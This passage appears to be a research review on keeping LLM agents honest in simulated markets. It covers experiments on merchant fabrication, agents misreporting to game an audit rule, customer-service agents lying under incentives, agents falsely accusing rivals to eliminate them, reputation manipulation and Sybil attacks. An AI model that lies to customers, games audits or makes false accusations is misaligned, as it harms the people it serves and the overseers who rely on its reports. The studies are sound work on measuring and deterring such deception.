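Yang and colleagues first tested whether asking models to be honest was enough. Under competitive pressure, models given a fixed honesty instruction had fabrication rates between 63% and 80%. Of six wordings, only a warning that false claims lead to complaints and a loss of reputation helped much, and only with two of the four models. Under one kind of pressure, the fabrication rate with this warning fell to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 81% for Gemma 3 27B and 72%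 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The prompts that created the pressure also undermined the honesty instruction. In one, the merchant's "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers." The high rates therefore show how models resolve contradictory instructions, but they are weaker evidence that honesty instructions fail when nothing in the prompt contradicts them.

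The researchers then compared penalty rules in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds. An honest merchant loses sales only through mistaken complaints, so the sales it keeps show how well each rule tolerates those mistakes.

| Rule | Honest merchant's sales kept |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Constant penalty, c = 3 | 91% |
| Recent complaints count more | 96% |
| Average over the whole history | 96% |
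| Penalty once accumulated complaints pass a limit | 96% |
| Yang and colleagues' rule without τ | 89% |
| Yang and colleagues' full rule | 100% |

The full rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest merchants with all four models. Buyers are protected partly because merchants with bad ratings sell less, which can happen without any merchant becoming more honest. That may be enough for a platform that only wants to protect buyers, but a designer who wants truthful agents also needs merchants to change what they claim.

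### The penalty alone hardly changed behaviour

To find out whether they did, Yang and colleagues ran 30 merchants for six rounds in four versions of the market.

| Version | Reputation penalty | Note added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Generic advice to review the listing process |
| C | Yes | The same generic advice |
| D | Yes | A note about the merchant's loss |

The note in D appeared only after the merchant's reputation had fallen. The generic notes in B and C were a placebo. They were about as long as the note in D and appeared in the same rounds, but didn't mention reputation, sales or honesty.

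The generic note changed fabrication by at most four percentage points, and adding the penalty to it changed almost nothing. Fabrication was 57 to 62 points lower in D than in B for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and 17 to 34 points lower for the two closed ones. These figures are for a version of the note that stayed in the prompt after the first loss. When the note appeared only in the round after a merchant's reputation fell, merchants went back to fabricating as soon as their reputations recovered.

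Version C matters most for theory because it has the features an economic model needs: lying reduces sales, the merchant sees its rating and its sales, and it is instructed to maximise long-run sales. The merchants still kept lying. They may not have worked out that their false claims had caused the losses, since they learned from the prompt that sales depend on reputation but not what lowers reputation.

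A further version closed that gap by explaining in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, which lower a merchant's reputation and leave it with fewer buyers. This explanation changed the merchants' stated reasons more than their choices. Between 27% and 69% of the reasons described correcting a claim that had lost them sales, but fabrication stayed near 50%. With the note about the loss, 62% to 80% of the reasons did so, and fabrication fell to between 6% and 31%.

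### Self-interest or a well-timed instruction

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants are honest out of self-interest, because they lie when lying carries no penalty and stop when it loses them sales. They point out that the note contains no mention of honesty or fabrication. But the note attributes the loss to the merchant's last change and includes the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." The longer-lasting version adds an instruction not to reintroduce the change even after the merchant's reputation has recovered.

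An agent that only obeys its prompt would behave the same way as one that cares about sales. Comparing C with D shows that the content of the note matters, but it can't distinguish these two explanations because the placebo contains no diagnosis and no order to undo anything. The stated reasons can't distinguish them either. They count as self-correction if they blame a fall in reputation or sales on the merchant's own claim, and the note already contains most of that reasoning.

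Two more versions of the experiment would help separate the effect of the note from the effect of losing reputation. One would send the same note to merchants whose reputations had not fallen. If they also removed their false claims, the note could produce the change without any real loss. The other would report a real loss but leave out the order. Prompting seems the better explanation so far, since merchants that suffered the penalty without the order barely changed.

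The incentive may still work on the software's owner rather than the language model. The platform controls the penalty, but the note is part of the merchant's software. An owner who sees that false claims reduce sales has a reason to add such a note or choose a more honest model. The owner would then be the self-interested party that the theory needs, and the language model would carry out the owner's instructions.

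All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The complaints come from a formula, and no simulated buyer learns to distrust a merchant's claims or complains to hurt a rival. So we can't infer from the experiment how well the penalty would work with current models or real customers.

### When models respond to payoffs

Newer models show the same gap between knowing a rule and working out what it rewards. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five Qwen and DeepSeek models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. An auditor then checked some of the reports by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the answer changed.

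The score was proper, but under one auditing rule the auditor mostly checked the parts that the model had called important. If changing a part alters the answer half the time and the auditor tries three changes, an honest report of 50% loses 0.083 points on average through sampling error, while a report of zero avoids the audit and loses nothing. A perfectly rational agent in a simulation therefore reported only 63% of the parts truthfully. When the auditor used a tenth of its checks on parts chosen regardless of the report, truthful reports rose to about 98%.

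The language models followed this logic almost perfectly when a table listed the payoff of each possible report. They hid their influences under the first rule and reported truthfully when audits didn't depend on the report. They followed the logic much less when the prompt only described the rule. A designer therefore can't count on an incentive-compatible rule to make these models truthful, because the proof assumes that the agent finds the report with the highest payoff. A flawed rule may also do little damage until somebody shows the models how to exploit it.

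A stake can also help when buyers discover the truth after paying. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which GPT-4o plays both sellers and buyers. A seller earns $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. If it attaches a warrant, it stakes $8, which it loses if a buyer pays $1 to challenge the claim and succeeds. Cheating with a warrant earns more than honestly selling a high-quality product only if fewer than a quarter of deceived buyers challenge.

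Misrepresented sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run with ratings alone to 14.0 with ratings and warrants, even though total sales rose. Each average comes from only five runs, and the results varied a lot between runs. In a simulated price war, warrants reduced misrepresented sales only slightly, from an average of 9.8 to 8.0.

In all the runs with financial pressure, sellers also read each other's messages. Misrepresented sales with ratings alone were between 7.4 and 9.8 in these runs, far below the original 45.8, even though the payoffs hadn't changed. Something in the messages apparently reduced cheating by more than the $8 stake had.

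Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, study services in which customers often can't tell whether an expert did more than was needed, such as an unnecessary car repair. The experts and customers are GPT-5.1 agents that interact for 16 rounds. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects on fraud. Standard theory predicts no effect, because an expert has no reputation to protect in the last round, so none in the round before, and so on back to the first. In similar experiments with people, reputation had clearer benefits.

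In another version, customers could see which treatment they had received, but experts kept cheating. The customer agents looked for low prices. In theory, they should have looked for experts that earn the same profit on every treatment, because such experts have no reason to choose the wrong one, and competition should then have made experts honest.

The objective in the prompt mattered much more. Experts told to care about equality or total welfare rarely cheated, while self-interested experts and those given no objective often did. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) studies a similar market where experts must solve the customer's problem. There, experts told to maximise total welfare still overcharged. This was consistent with the instruction's wording, because overcharging moves money from the customer to the expert without changing the total.

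Offering a reward can even make agents less compliant. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents acting as auditors faced pressure to change an estimate. They gave in less when the message contained an inducement, such as a hint about employment, than when it contained neutral text of the same length, and they were 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter. The models apparently treated the inducement as improper and responded as auditing standards require.

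### Separating lies from ignorance

Yang and colleagues score each listing against the product's full record, but the merchant may have seen only part of that record, so the score measures accuracy rather than honesty.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a test in which a model plays a customer-service agent in one of eight fields, such as refunds, security deposits or debt collection. Before the conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record, then answers a neutral question to check whether it knows what the customer is entitled to. The main results include only cases where the customer is owed something and the model said so in its answer.

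The same model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three prompts. The first instructs it to follow the policy, the second gives it a business reason to deny the claim, and the third instructs it to deny the claim and make up an explanation. Another model, GPT-5.1, checks for false statements and must quote the agent's words for each one. The table gives the percentage of conversations with a lie for six of the 18 models, averaged over three levels of customer trust.

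| Model | Follow the policy | Business incentive | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 13 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 29 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 53 | 86 |

On average, the 18 models lied about 25% of the time when given the incentive and 69% of the time when ordered to deceive. They correctly identified what customers were owed in at least 89% of cases, and the main results exclude the rest, so ignorance explains little of the lying. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which were both merchants in Yang and colleagues' market, lied much more often than the most honest models here, so results from that market may not apply to other models.

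The neutral question confirms the model's knowledge only of what the customer is owed. An agent might also invent a fee or a deadline, so some false claims could be mistakes rather than lies. Among the 15 models with complete records, the lying rate with the incentive falls from 21.9% to 14.7% when the count includes only lies in conversations where the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed.

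The prompt in the published refund example also does more than offer a payoff. It tells the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation", which an agent might read as permission to lie. Because the agent loses no later business if the customer catches a lie, the example measures willingness to deceive and doesn't test whether a penalty would deter it.

Training Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for giving customers what they were owed reduced its rate of lying under the incentive from 51% to 40%. Training it with a reward for the company's preferred outcome did not clearly increase lying, possibly because only 10% of its practice conversations reached that outcome, leaving it few examples to learn from.

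The simulated customers caught fewer lies when they trusted the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most often under the incentive, distrustful customers detected an average of 72% of lies, and trusting customers detected 32%. This resembles Yang and colleagues' assumption that trusted merchants draw fewer complaints per lie. But the researchers instructed trusting customers to check less, so a platform can't use the result to estimate how quickly real complaints decline as an agent's reputation grows, which it would need to know to set λ.

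## Whether reputation holds up when agents manipulate the ratings

The simulated buyers who complained about dishonest merchants had nothing to gain from a false complaint. In many systems, however, the agents that judge each other also compete. If the port agent gets the weather agent removed by accusing it of inventing data, the planner will have to rely more on the port agent, whether or not the accusation is true.

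Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulate three environments. In one, agents market products on social media and compete for simulated users' votes. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and users pick the better answer. In the third, fishing firms share a lake whose fish stock replenishes itself but can collapse if they catch too much. Each environment has written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and any agent can accuse another of breaking them. In the simplest version, an accusation immediately removes the accused agent, which then earns nothing more.

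Half the agents in each simulation are bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by training a Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They made others with one of three prompts. The first told agents to win at all costs, the second also hinted that accusations could eliminate rivals, and the third explicitly told agents to use accusations this way.

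In the marketing and chatbot environments, the trained bad agents' accusations were false much more often than the good agents' were. The simple mechanism removed agents that had broken no norms almost as fast as it removed repeat offenders. One bad agent reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". In fishing, the same agents' accusations were mostly accurate. A marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, but a fishing firm gains most when the firms that overfish are removed. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective, and in fishing they accused so many others that most agents were gone within three rounds.

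A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave similar results, and raising the number of marketing or chatbot agents from 16 to 64 made no clear difference. The counts of false accusations are probably somewhat too high, because an accusation counted as false whenever a judge model hadn't flagged the accused, and that judge missed 20% to 24% of the violators that a more thorough judge found. The agents' reasoning is better evidence of intent. In it, the bad agents linked accusations to eliminating competitors far more often than the good ones.

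### Weighting accusations by the accuser's record

An obvious improvement is to check each accusation before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt use a very small language model for this, since a large one would be too expensive. But the platform then has to pay for every check, and an agent whose accusation fails can try again in the next round. They therefore give each agent a reputation as an accuser:

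reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty),

where v is the number of its accusations that the checker has confirmed. The penalty depends on f, the number it has rejected. An agent with no record starts at 2/3.

Each accusation adds the accuser's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the checker examines the accused once that score reaches 2/3. One accusation from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check. Ye and Steinhardt compare three penalties:

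| Penalty | Reputation after 10 confirmed and 10 rejected | Confirmed accusations needed to offset 10 rejected | Most rejected accusations in 300 without ending below 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: f | 12/23 = 0.52 | 20 | 100 |
| Triple: 3f | 12/43 = 0.28 | 60 | 42 |
| Escalating: 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f) | 12/178 = 0.07 | 330 | 9 |

Two accusations are enough to trigger a check at a reputation of 0.52, but it takes ten at 0.07. With the equal penalty, an agent can keep its starting reputation indefinitely by making two true accusations for every false one. The triple penalty raises that number to six, but it stays at six however often the agent lies. Under the escalating penalty, each further false accusation takes more true ones to offset than the last.

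The escalating penalty also harms honest agents, because they are sometimes wrong. Suppose the checker confirms 95% of an honest agent's accusations. The agent's reputation is 0.68 after 100 accusations and 0.20 after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, too few for this to matter. A permanent system would have to let old mistakes expire, much as Cairn gives old ratings less weight.

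### Removing every false accuser

A harsher rule removes any agent whose accusation the checker rejects. The table compares the rules for two kinds of bad agent, scoring each rule on how well it removes bad agents while sparing good ones. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better.

| Rule | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
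|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check every accusation | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Also remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reputation, equal penalty | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reputation, escalating penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing false accusers works best when bad agents make false accusations constantly. This rule had the highest score in 5 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and in all 5 the prompt had suggested or ordered abuse. But it also had the lowest score of any rule, 0.72, which is worse than removing agents at random.

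The harsh rule also removes good agents that make an honest mistake, or that are right when the checker is wrong. If a good agent makes one accusation per round and the checker rejects 5% of them, the agent has a 46% chance of surviving 15 rounds. Under the reputation rules, a rejected accusation reduces the accuser's influence but never removes it. In the marketing environment with agents prompted to win at all costs, the harsh rule removed about as many bad agents by the end as the escalating penalty did, but roughly twice as many good ones.

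The escalating penalty came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and never scored below 1.77, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. This is good evidence that considering an accuser's record helps, at least against agents that don't adapt to the rule. An agent that does adapt could make six true accusations, then rely on that record when it makes one false accusation against its most important rival. The false accusation would still have to get past the checker model, but Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could try to fool that model directly.

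### Gossip about who is honest

Many groups have no checker, so their members learn whom to trust mainly from what they tell each other, and members who talk about others' reputations also have their own to protect. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, model this with simple programs instead of language models. The agents talk only about how honest each of them is, and each wants the others to think it honest.

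Each agent keeps two numbers for every other agent, roughly how many honest statements (h) and dishonest statements (d) it thinks that agent has made. It estimates the other agent's honesty at (h + 1)/(h + d + 2), so seven honest statements and one lie give 80%. An agent that speaks honestly passes on its own two numbers. An agent that lies starts from what it thinks the listener already believes, then shifts this up when talking about itself or a friend and down when talking about an enemy. An agent counts as a friend anyone who has recently spoken better of it than most others have.

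Listeners give more weight to speakers they consider honest and to claims close to what they already believe. A speaker who lies also gives the lie away 10% of the time. If a speaker describes itself as much worse than the listener thought, the listener treats this as a sincere confession.

The main simulations have three agents. One is truthful 97% of the time, another 80%, and the third is mostly dishonest (the paper gives its honesty as 27% in one place and 14% in another). Over 100 runs, the third agent's average reputation was about 0.2, but it doubled to 0.4 when the agent never told the truth. The reputation rose because an agent that always lies never admits its dishonesty. An occasionally honest agent sometimes does, and its listeners believe the admission and repeat it.

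Enßlin and colleagues also tested more elaborate strategies, in which the agent always lies and keeps track of what the others believe:

| Strategy | What the agent does | Result with three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | Flatters its listeners and seeks out the least trusted ones | Highest average reputation |
| Dominant | Praises itself to the most trusted agents | Most often above 0.95, ten times as often as an agent that lies without this strategy |
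| Destructive | Attacks its enemies' reputations and never gives a lie away | Average of 0.45, while the others often fall to almost nothing |

Some of these gains come from honest agents' losses. Even when the dishonest agent used no special strategy, the agent that was truthful 97% of the time had an average reputation of only about 0.65, slightly below that of the agent that was truthful 80% of the time. The most honest agent often contradicts what the group believes, so the others take it for a liar. When the dominant agent won over the group, the most honest agent's reputation often fell below 0.05. The strategies still worked in groups of four and five, but the gains were smaller.

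Agents can also overcome a listener's scepticism by repeating a claim. Listeners use the last ten messages they received to decide how surprising a claim must be to count as a lie. In one test, an agent kept claiming to be almost perfectly honest. Two of the three listeners at first trusted it less after each claim, but after five rounds extreme claims had become normal and their trust began to rise. The listener that had been most sceptical at the start changed its mind the most. A listener that also compared each message with what the speaker seemed to believe eventually recognised the propaganda.

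The simulation by Enßlin and colleagues shows that a reputation for honesty can reward dishonesty if it rests only on what others say. It doesn't show that agents would learn to lie, because Enßlin and colleagues chose the strategies by hand, and each agent's honesty and strategy are fixed throughout the game. Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022), in *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation*, ran a version with 50 agents and no special strategies. Some agents still gained reputation from a false image, and agents that hid their own opinions had an advantage in trading information.

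### Gossip among language-model agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with language models. Its main game pairs agents at random. One agent, the donor, can give up an amount c to give the other, the recipient, a larger amount b. The two then switch roles and get new partners, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor. After each meeting, the recipient can post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism.

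Suppose all agents help only those who have never refused anyone. A donor that helps gives up c points now and receives b points in the next round, when it is the recipient. If it values the next round at a fraction g of the present one, helping is worthwhile when g × b is at least c. For example, if a donor gives up 1 point to help and receives 5 in the next round, it needs to value that round at only 20% of the present one. Agents have this incentive only if the messages are informative. Babbling, in which messages carry no information and agents ignore them, is also an equilibrium here, and it leaves nobody with a reason to help.

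Without gossip messages, six of the eight models never helped, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. With gossip, rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode. When the game had a known last round, most reasoning models did not help even with gossip, as the theory predicts.

Each result comes from five runs, and some models varied a great deal from run to run. The rules describe a game without end, but judging from the scores, each agent seems to have made only four decisions as a donor. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to the prospect of a long game than of whether cooperation would last.

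Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that had refused to help. Replacing the gossip with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant, and even with that agreement several models did worse than with gossip.

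The results probably differ from Ye and Steinhardt's because the speakers have different incentives. A recipient in the donation game will never meet the donor again and gains nothing from harming it, so it has little reason to lie. In the marketing environment, removing a competitor leaves more votes for the remaining agents. Two liars among otherwise disinterested speakers are also much easier to handle than a market where half the agents are trying to eliminate their rivals.

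Outside such experiments, agents may gossip less than people do. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) finds less gossip on Moltbook than on PTT, a comparable human forum. But a single deceived agent can do a lot of harm. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone posing as an agent's owner got it to email fabricated accusations about a person to its entire mailing list.

### Starting again under a new name

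All these penalties work only if an agent keeps its identity. Under the escalating penalty, an agent that makes ten true and ten false accusations ends up with a reputation of 0.07. If it can open a new account, its reputation returns to 2/3. An agent that changes accounts after every false accusation avoids the penalty, and the platform has to check all its accusations, as it did before it kept records.

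Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study what happens when new identities are easy to obtain. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a reputation.

Suppose an established agent earns 10 points a week, a newcomer earns 4, and an agent can gain 30 points by cheating once and starting again under a new name. The agent then earns 6 fewer points for every week it remains a newcomer, so the prospect of starting over deters cheating only if agents remain newcomers for more than five weeks. But honest newcomers would also earn at least 30 fewer points than established agents over that period.

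The cooperation lost by distrusting newcomers is hard to avoid. In a model with many agents that meet at random, live for a limited time and occasionally make mistakes, Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they establish a reputation. To get much more cooperation, the designer would have to change the rules about identities.

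An entry fee of more than 30 points would let other agents trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out honest agents that expect to earn less than the fee. A refundable deposit burdens honest agents less, because they give up only the use of the money. If the platform catches a quarter of all cheating, the deposit has to exceed 120 points to deter an agent from cheating for a 30-point gain. However, dishonest rivals can do more harm with false accusations if an accused agent can lose its deposit.

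### Using many names at once

An owner can also run many accounts at once and have them praise each other, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. Copying a software agent takes almost no effort, so the number of accounts that support a claim is weak evidence for it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* identifies about eleven approaches but no general solution.

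One defence is to weight votes by stake instead of giving each account one vote. Ten accounts with one point each then have the same weight as one account with ten points. Weighted-score wagering has this property. The drawback is that a wealthy owner has a lot of influence regardless of how much it knows.

Another defence, *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006), uses the social network of trust among identities to limit the influence of fake ones. An attacker can create as many accounts as it likes, but getting honest users to trust them is much harder.

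EigenTrust, an algorithm that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, uses the same idea to calculate reputations. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the agents it has had good experiences with. The system then looks for scores that satisfy

trust in an agent = (1 − a) × trust passed on by others + a × starting trust.

An agent passes on trust equal to its own score times the share it gives the other agent. The designer gives the starting trust to a few agents it already knows to be reliable, and the parameter *a* determines how much that choice counts.

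Suppose an owner has a thousand accounts that trust only each other, and a is 0.2. If no honest agent trusts any of them, their combined score is zero. If honest agents place 5% of their trust in these accounts, the accounts end up with about 17% of all trust, because they keep passing it among themselves. The total would be the same with ten accounts or a million.

Raising a to 0.5 cuts their share to about 5%, but makes everyone's reputation depend more on the designer's initial choice. The owner can also earn honest agents' trust by behaving well with a few accounts, then use those accounts to vouch for the rest. Trust propagation therefore protects better against an owner with many accounts than against agents that build up a reputation in order to exploit it.

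### When token holders vote on what is true

Some blockchain systems let people stake money on disputed facts. The prediction market Polymarket uses one called UMA to settle many of its bets. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody disputes it. If a dispute escalates, holders of UMA's tokens vote, and those who have staked more tokens get more votes. Voters on the winning side earn rewards, while those on the losing side can lose part of their stake.

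A scheme that pays voters for agreeing with the majority can reward the expected answer more than the true one. A large holder makes this worse. If one holder has 25% of the votes, its side needs only a third of the remaining votes to reach half. Other voters who expect that side to win then have a reason to join it, whatever they believe is true.

In March 2025, token holders voting on a disputed Polymarket question decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments didn't sign one until 30 April. People had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to the deal before April. Press reports at the time attributed about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, to a single holder using three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but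 refused to give refunds.

The vote isn't proof that the large holder lied or had bet on "yes". Some voters may have read the question differently, and others may have voted the way they expected the majority to vote. The system's weakness was that people could buy influence over the verdict and also bet on the outcome. Splitting votes across three accounts gave the holder no extra power, so this wasn't a Sybil attack in the usual sense. Staked voting is safer when buying a majority would cost much more than the amount of money that depends on the verdict, and when people with a bet on the outcome can't vote.

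### Public reputation records for agents

Developers are building similar infrastructure for software agents. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, defines three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another stores feedback from its clients, and the third records the results of independent checks of its work. An agent can therefore take its record from one marketplace to another, and anyone can see who left which feedback.

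A public record makes manipulation easier to investigate, but it doesn't show which feedback is honest. The standard warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputations of fake agents, and it leaves others to decide which reviewers to trust. A service that averaged all the feedback would be vulnerable to the attacks described above. It could instead weight reviewers by their own records, or start from a few it knows, using the methods of Ye and Steinhardt or EigenTrust.

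The registry identity also belongs to an account, not to a particular language model. An owner can build up a good record with a careful model and then replace it with a cheaper or less honest one, or sell the account. The old ratings would remain an accurate history, but of a different agent from the one now making the claims. A registry could reduce this problem by recording changes of model or owner and giving less weight to earlier ratings, but it would need a way to verify that owners disclose the changes.
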